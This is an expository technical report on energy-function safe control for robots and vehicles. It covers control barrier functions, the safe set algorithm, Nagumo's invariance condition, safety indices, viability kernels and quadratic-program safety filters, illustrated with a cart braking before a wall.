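# Safe control with energy functions: barrier functions, the safe set algorithm and the invariance of safe sets

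## Safety as a set that the system never leaves

Energy-function-based safe control is a family of methods for keeping a machine, such as a robot arm or a car, out of dangerous states while it carries out its task. The designer picks a function φ that gives every state a number, low for safe states and high for dangerous ones. While the machine runs, a program computes how fast φ is changing and, where necessary, alters the machine's commands to keep φ from rising above a limit, conventionally zero. Engineers call φ an energy function by analogy with physical energy, though its units need not be joules. The two main forms are the control barrier function, which dates from 2007 and reached its modern form in 2014, and the safe set algorithm, also from 2014.

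Barrier functions and the safe set algorithm use the same definition of safety. A machine is safe if its state starts inside a certain set and never leaves it. This property is stronger than it may look, and most of the difficulty comes from choosing a set that the state can always be kept inside.

### States, controls and safety filters

The state x of a machine is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that contains everything about the present that matters for its future motion. The control u is the list of numbers that the machine can choose at each moment, such as motor torques. The standard model of how the state changes, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, and Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, both use, is

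ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The dot means rate of change in time. The drift f(x) is how the state moves when the control u is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly the control affects each part of the state. Such a system is called control-affine because u enters only linearly, though f and g can be nonlinear in x. Actuators have limits, so u must lie in some set U.

The linearity in u carries over to the energy function. By the chain rule,

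φ̇ = ∇φ·f(x) + ∇φ·g(x)u = Lfφ + Lgφ·u,

where Lfφ is the part of the change that comes from the system's own motion and Lgφ is the sensitivity of φ̇ to the control. The methods all impose some upper bound ξ on this rate, φ̇ ≤ ξ. At a given state, Lfφ and Lgφ are just known numbers, so the bound is a single linear inequality in u, which a computer can handle many times a second.

A planner, task controller or learned policy outputs a nominal control u0 for the task, chosen without regard to safety. If u0 breaks the bound, a safety filter between that source and the actuators replaces it with a nearby control that satisfies the bound. Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, divides the work this way between a slow long-term planner for efficiency and a fast short-term planner for safety. The filter needs only the value of u0 and a model of the machine, so it can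 be attached to a controller that nobody can analyse, including a policy learned from demonstrations.

### A cart in front of a wall

A cart moves on a straight track that ends in a wall. It is p metres from the wall and has velocity v, which is negative when the cart moves towards the wall. The control u is the cart's acceleration, and the motor and brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s² in either direction, so |u| ≤ 5. The state is x = (p, v), and the dynamics are ṗ = v and v̇ = u, which is the control-affine form with f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Control theorists call this system a double integrator. The cart must not go through the wall, so the requirement is p ≥ 0. The states that meet this requirement at the current instant form the specification set.

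The cart satisfies p ≥ 0 even when it is exactly at the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. With the brakes fully on, its position after t seconds is −2t + 2.5t², which is negative between t = 0 and t = 0.8 s, and the cart gets as far as 40 cm inside the wall. No control within the limits does better. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) illustrates this with a cart that arrives at the speed of light, but any negative v at p = 0 makes crossing the wall unavoidable.

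A collision can also become unavoidable well before the cart reaches the wall. Full braking at 5 m/s² from velocity v takes v²/10 metres, so a cart going at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. If it has only 8 m left, it still meets the requirement, and continues to do so for 1.1 seconds of full braking, but then it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Kim gives the general condition for a cart moving towards the wall: it can stay out of the wall only if p ≥ v²/(2u_max), where u_max is the largest available deceleration. For this cart, the condition is p ≥ v²/10.

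### Forward invariance

The specification set lacks forward invariance. For a system whose controller is already fixed, Ames and colleagues call a set C forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. They connect this with the idea of safety that Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977, the property that bad things do not happen. Invariance is a safety property in this sense because a trajectory that never leaves C never reaches any bad state outside it.

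The corresponding property before a controller is chosen is control invariance, which means that from every state in the set, at least one control input keeps the state inside for all time. The set p ≥ 0 is not control invariant for the cart. The smaller set of states with p ≥ 0, and also p ≥ v²/10 whenever v is negative, is control invariant, because full braking from any of these states stops the cart before p becomes negative. This smaller set is not forward invariant under every controller, since a cart that starts with negative v and never brakes will leave it.

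A safety argument therefore involves two sets, the specification set and a forward invariant set inside it. Such an invariant set is easy to find if the machine doesn't have to do anything. For example, a parked cart with its control fixed at zero stays parked, so the states with p ≥ 0 and v = 0 are forward invariant under that controller. The practical aim is to find a forward invariant set large enough for the machine to do its work.

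Kim objects to establishing safety by experiment because a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, and notes that robotics demonstrations typically rest on between ten and a hundred. Such a failure need not be due to chance. If the cart's controller cruises towards the wall and brakes fully once p falls to 10 m, it succeeds in every trial that starts far away at 10 m/s or less. At 11 m/s the stopping distance is 12.1 m, so it fails every time. If failures are random, a million clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million, with 95% confidence, but only if future starts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Forward invariance, by contrast, covers every start in the set and all later times.

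A proof of invariance applies to the model, though. If the track is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a proof that assumed 5 m/s² does not apply to the real cart, and a few trials would quickly reveal the problem. Kim accepts that experiments expose failure modes but objects to treating them as a proof of invariance.

### Nagumo's condition

Checking forward invariance directly from the definition would mean computing the trajectory from every state in the set, for all time. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published conditions that avoid this. For a set C = {x : φ(x) ≤ 0}, with φ smooth and its gradient nonzero on the boundary, the modern statement is:

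C is forward invariant if and only if φ̇ ≤ 0 at every state where φ = 0.

The condition depends only on the system's velocity at the boundary of the safe set. Once the controller is fixed, u is a known function of the state, and the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u gives this velocity without having to be solved.

To see why the condition suffices, suppose a trajectory starts inside C and later leaves. Because the state moves continuously, φ also changes continuously, so it must reach zero and then rise above it. But if φ̇ is strictly negative at every boundary state, φ is falling whenever it reaches zero, so the trajectory turns back inside. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) contains this strict version as one of Nagumo's theorems, with the set already written as φ ≤ 0.

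When φ̇ is zero on the boundary, the trajectory moves along the edge and the argument needs more care. Nagumo's most general result does not use φ. Roughly, it requires that for each point of a closed set, there are arbitrarily short times after which moving at the current velocity would lead almost exactly to a point in the set. This guarantees that at least one solution stays in the set for a while. If several solutions can start from the same state, another might leave, so Nagumo rules this out by also bounding how fast f varies near the set. The full invariance theorem for control barrier functions has similar premises. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats it as a corollary of Nagumo's theorem.

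*To Do or Not to Do* (2026), a paper on robot policies learned from demonstrations, gives the geometric version of this condition. At the boundary of the set, the velocity vector has to point into the set or along its edge, while inside the set it can point in any direction.

For the cart, the obvious energy function is φ = −p, which is at most zero exactly when p ≥ 0. Then φ̇ = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so Lgφ = 0. At the wall, Nagumo's condition becomes v ≥ 0. It fails at every boundary state where the cart is moving towards the wall, and no choice of u can make it hold. The earlier calculation with the 2 m/s cart showed the same problem, but it required solving for the motion.

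The set based on stopping distance does better. For v < 0, let φ = v²/10 − p. Then φ̇ = v(u/5 − 1), and since v is negative, φ̇ ≤ 0 requires u ≥ 5, which is the most the brakes can deliver. Under full braking φ̇ is zero, so the cart moves along the boundary of the set until it comes to rest touching the wall.

### From potential fields to control barrier functions

Robotics started from artificial potential fields rather than from Nagumo. Khatib (1986), at Stanford, proposed them for robot arms and mobile robots. The target attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot follows the sum of the forces. Engineers had usually left collision avoidance to high-level planning, and Khatib's method let the fast low-level controller handle much of it. The repulsion works well when the control sets the robot's velocity directly. Kim points out that the intuition does not carry over unchanged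 to robots with inertia and limited acceleration. For example, a push away from the wall that begins too late cannot stop the cart in time.

Mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's theorem more than once; Ames and colleagues name Bony and Brezis, around 1970. Viability theory extended it from systems with fixed dynamics to systems with a control to choose. In the 2000s the theorem reappeared in verification, which aims to prove that a design behaves correctly. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) deals with systems that mix continuous motion and discrete switching. In the continuous case, a barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and not increasing wherever B = 0. Finding one proves the system safe without computing the states it can reach, the step that took the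 most computation in most existing methods. The search is difficult because the functions that satisfy the last condition do not form a convex set. The paper therefore also gives a stricter version, in which B must not increase anywhere, that convex optimisation can handle directly.

A barrier certificate checks a system whose behaviour is already fixed. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer adapted the idea to choosing controls and gave the first definition of a control barrier function. In effect, it required that at every point in the safe set there be a control that keeps φ from increasing. This guarantees invariance but is far too restrictive. With φ = −p, the cart could never move towards the wall, even from a kilometre away.

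The version in use today relaxes this. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, December 2014) allowed the danger measure to grow while the state is far from the boundary, as long as the permitted growth shrinks to zero as the state nears it. The paper applied this to a car that tries to hold a set speed but must keep a distance in metres behind the car ahead of at least half its speed in km/h, so 50 m at 100 km/h. The paper's barrier function goes to infinity at the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) added a form that goes to zero there instead, which avoids very large numbers in real-time code. In terms of φ, this second form requires φ̇ ≤ −α(φ), where α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. On the boundary, this reduces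 to Nagumo's condition φ̇ ≤ 0. Inside the safe set, φ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and φ may rise. Viability theory already contained the special case φ̇ ≤ −φ.

The safe set algorithm appeared the same year, from work on robots that share space with people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview* traces it to a 2014 paper by Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka. As described in Liu's dissertation, the algorithm is also based on invariance, choosing the robot's control so that the joint state of robot and human never leaves the safe set. It uses an energy function called a safety index. It does not change the nominal control while the index is negative, but once the index reaches zero, it requires the index to fall at a rate of at least η.

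By 2019 several such methods used the same kind of function under different names, such as potential function, safety index and barrier function. Wei and Liu put four of the methods into one framework: potential fields, the safe set algorithm, the barrier function method, and the sliding mode algorithm, which adds a strong corrective push whenever φ is at or above zero. They showed that each method scores danger with a scalar φ and changes the nominal control only along Lgφ, the one direction in control space that affects φ̇. The methods differ in when the correction starts and how large it is. The framework assumes that the control has no limits, which is not true of the cart.

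The remaining differences are partly due to sign conventions. Papers on barrier functions mostly use a function h that is positive in safe states, while Wei and Liu use a function φ that is negative there. This report uses φ = −h, so a state is safe when φ ≤ 0, and a higher φ means more danger. The table gives the main conditions in both notations.

| Work | Function in the original | Condition in terms of φ |
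|---|---|---|
| Nagumo, 1942, strict version | φ, at most 0 in the set | φ̇ < 0 where φ = 0 |
| Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004 | B, at most 0 on starting states | φ̇ ≤ 0 where φ = 0 |
| Ames and colleagues, 2014, with B = 1/h | B, infinite at the boundary | φ̇ ≤ −γφ³ where φ < 0, with γ > 0 |
| Ames and colleagues, 2017 | h, at least 0 in the set | φ̇ ≤ −α(φ) throughout the set |
| Liu, 2017, safe set algorithm | φ, at most 0 when safe | φ̇ ≤ −η where φ ≥ 0 |

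Substituting B = −1/φ into the original condition, Ḃ ≤ γ/B, gives the 2014 row, which is a special case of the 2017 row with α(φ) = γφ³. Changing the sign of h turns α(s) into −α(−s), which is also increasing and zero at zero. In the linear case the function does not change, so ḣ ≥ −λh becomes φ̇ ≤ −λφ with the same positive λ. Wei and Liu write the same condition as φ̇ ≤ λφ with a negative λ.

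## From a safety requirement to an energy function

The designer of a safety filter normally starts with a function φ0 that is ≤ 0 exactly where the machine meets the safety requirement. For a robot that must stay at least d_min from an obstacle, φ0 = d_min − d, where d is the current distance. For a humanoid robot that must stay upright, *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how far the robot's vertical axis is from true vertical and subtracts a tolerance. For the cart, φ0 = −p.

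Such functions are easy to write down, but most cannot serve as the energy function φ. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, point out that the distance to an obstacle describes the specification set correctly, but is a control barrier function only if the control acts directly on the robot's velocity. Most robots' motors produce forces instead.

### Relative degree

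As the previous section showed, the cart's φ̇0 = −v does not contain the control, which is the acceleration u, so a filter cannot adjust φ̇0 directly. Differentiating once more gives φ̈0 = −u, which does.

The relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it in time before the control appears. For this cart, φ0 has relative degree 2, and the control's coefficient in the second derivative, LgLfφ0, is −1. A safety filter needs an energy function with relative degree 1.

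Relative degree depends on the machine as well as the function. If the control were the cart's velocity, −p would have relative degree 1 and would work unchanged. Some requirements already contain a velocity. For example, differentiating the cruise-control rule of keeping a distance of half the speed in km/h once brings in the car's acceleration. Requirements on position alone usually have relative degree 2 when the control is a force or an acceleration. Ames and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that has to land its foot on a stepping stone.

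The formal definition also requires the control's coefficient to be nonzero at every state, which is not always true. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a wheeled robot that can accelerate at a rate a and turn at a rate w. Its distance from an obstacle satisfies

d̈ = −a cos α + v w sin α,

where α is the angle between its heading and the direction of the obstacle. When the robot stands still at right angles to the obstacle, both coefficients are zero, and no control has any immediate effect on d̈.

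### The safety index

The safe set algorithm deals with a high relative degree by adding time derivatives to φ0. Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space*, write the general linear form as

φ = φ0 + k1φ̇0 + k2φ̈0 + … + knφ0⁽ⁿ⁾,

where φ0⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th time derivative. The index has to meet two conditions:

- φ0⁽ⁿ⁾ has relative degree 1, so that the control appears when φ is differentiated once. This makes n one less than the relative degree of φ0.
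- All the roots of 1 + k1s + … + knsⁿ = 0 are real and negative.

For the cart, n = 1 and the index is

φ = −p − kv, with φ̇ = −v − ku.

Now Lfφ = −v and Lgφ = −k, so the filter can change φ̇ by braking. When the cart moves towards the wall, φ ≤ 0 means p ≥ k|v|, so the cart must be at least k seconds from the wall at its current speed. This has the same form as the cruise-control rule, in which k is 1.8 seconds. We will use k = 1 s for the cart.

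The condition on the roots matters when the filter holds the machine on the edge φ = 0, where φ0 obeys a linear differential equation whose solutions are determined by the roots. For the cart, the equation is p + kv = 0, the only root is −1/k, and the position is p(0)e^(−t/k), so the cart keeps slowing down and never reaches the wall. If k were negative, the root would be positive, and φ ≤ 0 would mean v ≤ 0 at the wall, so the cart could drive into the wall but could not back away.

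Complex roots cause overshooting, even if their real parts are negative. Suppose the cart's control is the rate of change of its acceleration, so that φ0 has relative degree 3 and the index needs two derivatives. With k1 = k2 = 1, the roots of 1 + s + s² are complex, and along φ = 0 the position obeys p̈ + ṗ + p = 0, a damped oscillation. A cart that starts at rest 5 m from the wall with an acceleration of −5 m/s² is on the edge φ = 0, and it goes about 80 cm into the wall before it swings back. With k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, both roots are −1. The same starting state is still on the edge, but the position is now 5(1 + t)e^(−t), which stays positive.

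The real-root condition is equivalent to a product form. If s stands for differentiation in time, then

φ = (1 + a1s)(1 + a2s)…(1 + ans)φ0,

with every ai positive. The roots are −1/ai.

Safety indices can also be nonlinear. Wei and Liu used

φ = d_min² − d² − kḋ

in their benchmark of safe control methods. Here d_min² − d² takes the place of d_min − d. Both are at most zero for exactly the same distances, but the squared version changes faster when the robot is far away. Zhao and colleagues describe the general pattern as φ0* + k1φ̇0 + … + knφ0⁽ⁿ⁾, where φ0* is any function that defines the same set as φ0, while the derivatives are still those of φ0 itself. Their own index for mobile robots is σ + d_min^n − d^n − kḋ, with an adjustable exponent n and a margin σ.

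### High-order barrier functions

The barrier-function literature deals with the same problem by a chain of inequalities. Cohen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Krstić and Bement in 2006 on control without overshoot. Nguyen and Sreenath developed it into exponential barrier functions in 2016, and Xiao and Belta into high-order barrier functions. For a function φ0 with relative degree r, the chain is

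ψ0 = φ0,
ψ1 = ψ̇0 + α1(ψ0),
ψ2 = ψ̇1 + α2(ψ1),

and so on up to ψr. Each αi is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The control first appears in ψr, and the filter imposes ψr ≤ 0. Exponential barrier functions are the case in which every αi is a positive constant times its argument.

Each link applies the barrier rule to the function before it. For example, ψ1 ≤ 0 means ψ̇0 ≤ −α1(ψ0), which keeps ψ0 from rising above zero. The filter cannot impose this inequality directly because ψ1 does not contain the control. It therefore applies the barrier rule to ψ1 as well, and repeats the step until it reaches an inequality that the control can satisfy.

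For the cart, with linear gains λ1 and λ2,

ψ1 = −v − λ1p,
ψ2 = −u − (λ1 + λ2)v − λ1λ2p.

The filter's condition ψ2 ≤ 0 becomes u ≥ −(λ1 + λ2)v − λ1λ2p. With λ1 = λ2 = 1 per second, a cart 6 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² or more.

This chain and the safety index describe the same set. Taking λ1 out as a factor gives

ψ1 = λ1(−p − v/λ1),

which is λ1 times the safety index with k = 1/λ1. A positive factor does not change where a function is negative, so ψ1 ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0 hold at the same states. The last link reduces as well. Substituting ψ1 = λ1φ into ψ̇1 ≤ −λ2ψ1 and dividing by λ1 leaves φ̇ ≤ −λ2φ, which is the linear barrier rule applied to the safety index. The gain λ1 therefore fixes the set, and λ2 only affects how abruptly the cart may approach its edge.

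The same holds at every order as long as everything is linear, because 1 + aᵢs equals aᵢ(s + 1/aᵢ). A safety index with constants a₁, …, aₙ is a positive multiple of ψₙ with gains λᵢ = 1/aᵢ, and real negative roots correspond to positive gains. The methods still impose different inequalities on φ̇, which the section "When each method intervenes, and how hard" compares.

Ames and colleagues also use the starting state to choose the gains. For ψ1 ≤ 0 to hold at the start, λ1 must be at least φ̇0/|φ0|. A cart 10 m away that approaches at 5 m/s needs λ1 ≥ 0.5 per second, or k ≤ 2 s. A larger λ1 works for more starting states, but it lets the cart get closer at speed, so the cart must brake harder later.

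### Where the nonlinear index departs from the barrier chain

Carnegie Mellon University calls the safety index a nonlinear variant of high-order barrier functions. How much the nonlinearity matters depends on the relative degree.

At relative degree 2, the nonlinear index φ0* + kφ̇0 is at most zero when φ̇0 ≤ −φ0*/k. The barrier chain requires φ̇0 ≤ −α1(φ0). The two sets are the same if α1(φ0) = φ0*/k. For Wei and Liu's index, this gives α1(s) = (2d_min·s − s²)/k, which is increasing while the distance d is positive. A barrier chain can therefore define the same set, but only with this particular nonlinear α1.

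Starting the chain from the squared distance with a linear gain gives a different set. The chain differentiates its starting function, so d_min² − d² contributes −2dḋ, whereas the safety index contains only −kḋ. Suppose that d_min = 1 m, k = 1 and λ1 = 1, and that the robot is 3 m from the obstacle. Under the safety index, the robot can approach at up to 8 m/s, since d² − d_min² = 8. Under the chain, this limit is divided by 2d = 6, which gives about 1.3 m/s.

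At relative degree 3, the index φ0* + k1φ̇0 + k2φ̈0 has constant coefficients on the derivatives. In a chain with a nonlinear α1, the coefficient of φ̇0 varies with the state, because differentiating α1(φ0) produces α1′(φ0)φ̇0. In general, therefore, no choice of gains makes the index and the chain equivalent.

The root condition also stops being sufficient. With k1 = 2, k2 = 1 and d_min = 1, for example, 1 + 2s + s² has both roots at −1. But close to the minimum distance, d_min² − d² is approximately 2(d_min − d), so the motion along φ = 0 follows 2 + 2s + s², whose roots are −1 ± i, and the robot overshoots. If it starts at rest 10 cm outside the minimum distance, it comes about 4 mm inside it. A designer can avoid this by including the slope of φ0* in the root condition, but the general form given by Zhao and colleagues omits it. The invariance proof by Chen and colleagues covers only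 the linear form.

### The set that stays invariant

For the cart, φ ≤ 0 is not enough for safety. A cart that is 1 m inside the wall and moving out at 2 m/s has φ = 1 − 2 = −1. The term −kv lowers φ when the cart moves away from the wall, and at high enough speed it makes φ negative even though the position violates the requirement.

The cart's state must therefore stay in the intersection of the sets φ0 ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0. On the part of the boundary where φ = 0, the filter keeps φ from increasing. On the part where p = 0, the filter does not constrain φ0 directly, but φ ≤ 0 reduces to −kv ≤ 0. The cart is then at rest or moving away from the wall, so p cannot become negative. Both conditions are needed because φ ≤ 0 limits the velocity at the wall and φ0 ≤ 0 excludes the states on the other side of it.

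Some energy functions need only one condition. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an inverted pendulum whose angle θ must stay within ±θ_max. In the sign convention used here, their function is

φ = θ² − θ_max² + ½(θ̇ + θ)².

The added term is a square, so it never lowers φ, and φ ≤ 0 implies that θ is within its limits. The term also depends on the angular velocity, which gives φ relative degree 1. Cohen and colleagues say that intuition or trial and error often produces such a function for simple systems, but that this approach may become intractable for complex ones.

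A higher relative degree adds conditions to the intersection. Zhao and colleagues, citing Liu and Tomizuka's 2014 paper, give the invariant set as φ0 ≤ 0 and φ ≤ 0 for indices of every order. Chen and colleagues point out that the 2014 proof depends on an unjustified assumption about which states the system can reach. They prove invariance for a smaller set, in which every partial product φj = (1 + a1s)…(1 + ajs)φ0, from φ0 to φn, is at most zero. Ames and colleagues likewise require the starting state to satisfy every condition in the barrier chain.

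The cart with relative degree 3 shows that the intermediate conditions are necessary. Let φ = −p − 2v − v̇, and suppose that the cart is 10 cm from the wall, approaching at 2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s². Then φ0 and φ both equal −0.1. If the cart keeps braking at this rate, φ falls further, so a filter that checks only φ does not intervene. The cart reaches the wall after about 0.05 seconds, still moving at 1.8 m/s. The intermediate function φ1 = −p − v is 1.9 at the start, so the smaller set excludes this state.

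### The cart's viability kernel

The safety index accounts for the cart's inertia but not for the strength of its brakes. The viability kernel accounts for both, because it is the set of all states from which the machine can meet the specification for all future time within its input limits. No energy function can guarantee safety from a state outside the kernel.

For the original cart, whose control is its acceleration, one can derive the kernel exactly. Suppose that the cart starts at p with a negative velocity v. No admissible control produces an acceleration above u_max, so after t seconds the position is at most

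p + vt + ½u_max·t².

This upper bound is smallest at t = |v|/u_max, where it equals p − v²/(2u_max). If that number is negative, the cart is inside the wall at that moment under every admissible control. If it is zero or positive, full braking stops the cart in time. The kernel is therefore the control invariant set that the previous section found from the stopping distance:

p ≥ 0, and also p ≥ v²/(2u_max) when v < 0.

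*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) uses the same condition at each end of a corridor with two walls, as an example of a control invariant set. The bound on the position shows that, with one wall, the set defined by this condition is also the largest control invariant set.

The boundary of the kernel is a parabola in speed, while the boundary of the set φ ≤ 0 is a straight line. The table compares them for u_max = 5 m/s² and k = 1 s.

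| Speed towards the wall | Distance needed for φ ≤ 0 | Distance needed in the kernel | Braking needed to stay on φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 0.4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 8 m/s | 8 m | 6.4 m | 8 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | 12 m | 14.4 m | 12 m/s² |

The linear set works up to 5 m/s, although it keeps the cart further back than necessary. At 12 m/s it contains states from which a crash is unavoidable.

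At speeds between 5 and 10 m/s, the linear set lies inside the kernel, but the brakes cannot always keep the cart in the linear set. At 8 m/s and 8 m from the wall, φ = 0, and φ̇ = 8 − 5 = 3 even under full braking. The index rises to 0.9 and returns to zero after 1.2 seconds. The cart stops safely, 1.6 m short of the wall, but the proof of invariance fails because the cart left the set. The linear set is control invariant only if the cart's approach speed stays below k·u_max, which is 5 m/s here. "Building an energy function that always leaves a control" covers how to choose k to meet this condition.

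A nonlinear index can make the fit to the kernel worse. The kernel allows an approach speed proportional to the square root of the distance to the wall. Wei and Liu's index allows a speed that grows with the square of the distance, so the edge of its safe set curves the other way. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an exponent n below 1 bends the edge towards the shape of the kernel.

### Reciprocal and zeroing barrier functions

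The energy functions in this section are all zero on the boundary of the set, and the barrier literature calls them zeroing barrier functions. The 2014 form, B = −1/φ, is a reciprocal barrier function. It goes to infinity at the boundary, which is where the word "barrier" comes from.

Reciprocal and zeroing barriers can enforce the same limit on the cart, as the substitution in the previous section showed, but they behave differently when the state is slightly outside the safe set. Suppose the cart is just inside the set, with φ = −0.01 and B = 100. If a measurement error or a gust of wind moves φ to +0.01, the formula gives B = −100. High values of B mean danger, so this would wrongly rate the cart as extremely safe. Ames and colleagues therefore usually prefer the zeroing form, though they note that reciprocal barriers can suit some applications better. A zeroing function is still meaningful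 outside the set, where the barrier rule φ̇ ≤ −λφ requires φ to fall, so the controller drives the state back towards the set.

### Why the value of φ is not a degree of safety

Wei and Liu introduce the energy function with the phrase "The lower, the safer." This is useful for understanding how a filter works, but the values of φ do not measure safety in any absolute sense, because many functions describe the same set.

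The cart's index φ = −p − v is −1 in state A, where the cart is 8 m from the wall and approaching at 7 m/s. It is −2 in state B, where the cart stands still 2 m from the wall, so B looks safer. Multiplying φ by 1 + p, which is positive wherever p ≥ 0, gives a new function that is negative at the same permitted states and therefore describes the same set. The new function is −9 at A and −6 at B, which makes A look safer.

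Lin and colleagues start from any valid barrier function and any finite number of states strictly inside its set. They prove that one can construct another valid barrier function for the same set with any chosen safe-side values and gradients at those states. The construction multiplies the original by a positive function that equals 1 near the boundary, so the barrier function is unchanged there. Inside the set, the construction makes α steep enough for the barrier condition to remain feasible.

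A measure of safety that does not depend on the choice of function therefore cannot use φ or its gradient at interior states. It cannot use φ̇ either, although φ̇ contains the dynamics. Lin and colleagues apply this result to reinforcement learning, where some designers add a barrier-function term to the reward. This term can give a higher reward to a state closer to the boundary than to one further away.

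The choice of function still affects how the machine moves. Arslan and Atanasov (2026), in *Control Barrier Corridors*, consider a robot that has to stay at least a distance r from a point obstacle. In terms of φ, their barrier functions are r^n − D^n, where D is the distance from the obstacle. Every positive exponent n gives the same safe set. If the robot controls its velocity directly, the rule φ̇ ≤ −λφ limits its speed towards the obstacle to λ(D^n − r^n)/(nD^(n−1)). With r = 1 m, D = 2 m and λ = 1 per second, the limit is 1 m/s for n = 1 (φ = −1), 0.75 m/s for n = 2 (φ = −3) and 0.47 m/s for n = 4 (φ = −15). The function with the lowest value, which would count as safest on Wei and Liu's reading, limits the robot's speed the most.

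Lin and colleagues accept that no single measure of safety suits every purpose. Distance to the boundary does not depend on the choice of φ, but it ignores the dynamics and the input limits. They propose the invariance authority demand, which at a state on the boundary is the smallest fraction of the actuators' full capability that can stop the machine from leaving the set. The demand of the set is the largest value on its boundary, and the set is control invariant exactly when this is at most 1.

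On the edge φ = 0 of the cart's linear set, the necessary braking is |v|/k, so the demand is |v|/5 with k = 1 s. If the cart never approaches faster than 2 m/s, the demand of the set is 0.4, and the set remains control invariant even if the brakes lose 60% of their force. At 8 m/s the demand is 1.6, so the cart would need brakes 1.6 times as strong. The kernel contains every state from which the cart can be saved, but on its parabolic edge the demand is 1 at every speed, because only full braking keeps the cart inside.

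## Correcting the nominal control by projection

At each state, many controls usually satisfy the bound Lfφ + Lgφ·u ≤ ξ, and most safety filters choose the one closest to the nominal control u0. Each method has its own rule for setting ξ, described in the section "When each method intervenes, and how hard", but the geometry is the same for any ξ.

### The nearest permitted control

Suppose the machine has two control inputs, so that every control is a point in a plane. The controls that give φ̇ = ξ lie on a straight line. Controls on one side of the line keep φ̇ below ξ and are permitted, while those on the other side push φ̇ above ξ and are forbidden. The vector Lgφ is perpendicular to the line and points towards the forbidden side.

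If u0 is in the permitted half, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted control is the foot of the perpendicular from u0 to the line, which mathematicians call the projection of u0 onto the permitted half. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

minimise ‖u − u0‖² subject to Lfφ + Lgφ·u ≤ ξ.

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program. Ames and colleagues present this one as the way to make an existing controller safe with the smallest possible change, and note that it has a closed-form solution when the control has no limits.

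To derive the solution, let e = Lfφ + Lgφ·u0 − ξ be the amount by which u0 exceeds the bound. Adding a correction d to u0 changes φ̇ by Lgφ·d, so d must satisfy Lgφ·d ≤ −e. A correction of length ‖d‖ can lower φ̇ by at most ‖Lgφ‖‖d‖, and it achieves this only if it points exactly against Lgφ. The shortest sufficient correction therefore has length e/‖Lgφ‖ and that direction, which gives

u = u0 − (e/‖Lgφ‖²)Lgφ if e > 0, and u = u0 otherwise.

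For example, let Lfφ = 2, Lgφ = (3, 4), ξ = −1 and u0 = (1, 0). The nominal control gives φ̇ = 2 + 3 = 5, so e = 6. Since ‖Lgφ‖² = 25, the filter returns

u = (1, 0) − (6/25)(3, 4) = (0.28, −0.96).

This control gives φ̇ = 2 + 0.84 − 3.84 = −1, which equals the bound. Most of the correction goes to the second input because φ̇ is more sensitive to it.

With a single input, the projection reduces to taking a maximum. For the cart's index φ = −p − v, the filter outputs the larger of u0 and −v − ξ.

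The length e/‖Lgφ‖ grows without bound as Lgφ approaches zero. If Lgφ is zero, the control has no effect on φ̇, so either every control satisfies the constraint or none does.

### Actuator limits belong in the program

If each input in the example must stay between −0.9 and 0.9, the answer (0.28, −0.96) is outside the limits. Clipping it to (0.28, −0.9) gives φ̇ = 2 + 0.84 − 3.6 = −0.76, which violates the safety constraint. Solving the quadratic program with the limits included gives (0.2, −0.9). The second input is at its limit and the first is reduced from 0.28 to 0.2, which brings φ̇ back to −1.

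Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact method for one safety constraint and separate limits on each input. The solution always has the form

uᵢ = clip(u0ᵢ − m·(Lgφ)ᵢ),

where clip moves a number to the nearest value within the limits and m ≥ 0 is the same for every input. The search for a whole control vector becomes a search for the smallest m that satisfies the constraint. In the example, the second input reaches −0.9 at m = 0.225, where φ̇ is still −0.625. From there only the first input can move, and φ̇ reaches −1 at m ≈ 0.267. With n inputs, at most 2n such events can occur along the way, because each input can leave one limit and arrive at the other only once.

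Clipping u0 before filtering it is not a substitute either. With the same Lfφ, Lgφ and limits, but with ξ = 2 and u0 = (2, 0), the exact answer is (0.9, −0.675). Clipping u0 to (0.9, 0) first and then filtering gives (0.576, −0.432). Both are safe, but the second is further from the original nominal control, (2, 0).

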